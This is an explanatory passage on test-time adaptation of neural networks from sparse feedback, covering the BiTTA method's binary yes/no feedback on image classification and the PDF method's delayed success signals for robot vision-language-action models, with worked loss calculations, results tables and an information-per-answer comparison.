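Checking an answer is usually easier than supplying one. Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback*, cite an experiment in which people took 11.7 seconds to choose among 50 classes and made mistakes 12.7% of the time. They took 1.6 seconds to make a yes-or-no comparison and made mistakes 0.8% of the time.

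Their method, BiTTA, runs each picture through the network four times with random parts switched off, and averages the probabilities. In each batch of 64, it asks whether the three least certain predictions are right. It also trusts any other prediction on which the full network and the averaged one agree. If π is the averaged probability of the predicted class, the loss is

L = 2 · mean(−ln π) over confirmed predictions + 2 · mean(ln π) over rejected ones + mean(−ln π) over trusted ones

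In the earlier example, a two-class classifier gives the wrong class a probability p of 0.7. Ignoring the factor of 2, the loss after a "no" has slope 1 − p = 0.3, so a step with learning rate 1 lowers p to 0.63. A step on the true label lowered it to 0.54, and an entropy step raised it to 0.74. If p is 0.99, the slope after a "no" is only 0.01, compared with 0.99 for a true label. This loss therefore suits uncertain predictions, for which BiTTA requests feedback, but does little to correct confident mistakes.

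Lee and colleagues tested BiTTA on the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, one after another. The frozen model was 57.2% accurate, and re-estimating the normalisation statistics raised this to 78.4%. BiTTA reached 58.9% with feedback alone, 82.6% with trusted predictions on unlabelled pictures alone, and 87.2% with both. Three feedback answers per batch were evidently too few to train the network alone, but they added 4.6 points when combined with trusted predictions.

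Feedback did not prevent every method from collapsing. On the 100-class version, Tent's average accuracy fell to 20.9% despite the same number of answers, compared with 53.7% from re-estimated statistics. With the same feedback, SAR reached 60.7% and BiTTA 62.5%.

BiTTA lost little accuracy when answers came a few batches late. Over longer delays, a "no" should lose more of its usefulness than a "yes". A "yes" identifies the right class, so it remains a complete label, but a "no" rules out only one class, which the model may have stopped predicting by the time the answer arrives.

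### One verdict for a whole task

A robot may make a hundred movements before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. In *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapt models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They find that such models often replay memorised motions. For example, a robot arm that failed to pick up a bowl still carried on towards the plate.

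Their method, PDF, leaves the model frozen and adds a small network that adjusts the score of each possible action:

z̃ = h_φ(f) + λ·h_θ(f)

Here f is the model's internal features, h_φ its frozen output layer and h_θ the added network, with 9 million parameters. During the task, the program makes up to three altered copies of each camera image, using more when the model is less certain, and chooses the action by majority vote. It stores the features as it goes. When the task ends and the result r arrives, it updates θ to reduce

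−(r − b) · ln π̃(action) + λ_KL · 1[r > b] · KL(π ‖ π̃)

where π is the frozen model's distribution over actions, π̃ is the corrected one and b is a baseline result. If r is above b, the first term makes the actions taken more likely, and otherwise it makes them less likely. The second term applies only after a good result and keeps the corrected distribution close to the original. (The paper prints the frozen distribution in the first term, but its text describes the corrected one, and only that one depends on θ.)

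Every action in the task gets the same r. If the robot grasps the bowl well but drops it at the last moment, the update discourages the grasp as well as the drop. Updates can distinguish the good action from the bad one only when averaged over many attempts.

After 50 training episodes, PDF succeeded in 77% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The frozen model, OpenVLA, succeeded in 69% when Zang and colleagues ran it themselves, although its published average was 75%. A second comparison separates the parts of the method, with success rates in per cent:

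| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 85 | 62 | 81 | 56 | 71 |
| Voting only | 80 | 50 | 77 | 56 | 66 |
| Feedback only | 86 | 67 | 81 | 57 | 73 |
| Both | 89 | 72 | 85 | 59 | 76 |

Voting without feedback made the robot worse on three of the four groups of tasks. Each average covers 2,000 attempts, so a difference of less than about 3 points could be due to chance. The 2-point gain from feedback alone is uncertain, while the 5-point gain from the full method is probably real. It is less clear how the two parts work together, because performance in another test generally fell as the program used more altered images.

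Zang and colleagues also tried PDF on 57 Atari video games, where r can be a score. It improved results on 47 of them. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, the average rose from 0.97 to 1.07.

### How much information each answer carries

Suppose a classifier with 50 classes is right half the time on the pictures sent to annotators, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other 49 classes. A yes-or-no answer about whether its prediction is correct then gives one bit of information, because both answers are equally likely, and a full label gives 1 + ½ log₂ 49 = 3.8 bits. At the speeds Lee and colleagues cite, and ignoring annotators' mistakes, yes-or-no answers give 0.63 bits per second and full labels give 0.33, so yes-or-no answers make better use of an annotator's time. If pictures are scarcer than time, as with a rare disease, full labels are the better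 choice.

A single verdict on a long task carries far less information than a correction for each step. If a robot makes 100 moves and has 16 options for each, a list of the right moves could contain 400 bits, while success or failure gives at most one. Fifty training episodes give at most 50 bits for adjusting 9 million parameters. If one particular move raises the success rate from 50% to 52%, it would take roughly 5,000 attempts with the move and 5,000 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. Such sparse feedback can be enough to make small corrections to a competent model, but hardly enough to train one from scratch.

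In forecasting, a score also leaves out the direction of the error. The full target of a 24-hour demand forecast shows how far and in which direction each of the 24 values was wrong. If the grid company learned only that the mean squared error was 4, it would know that the forecast was typically off by about 2 gigawatts, but not whether it was too high or too low. It could raise the next forecast slightly and see whether the score improved, but each trial would take another day, and demand might shift in the meantime.
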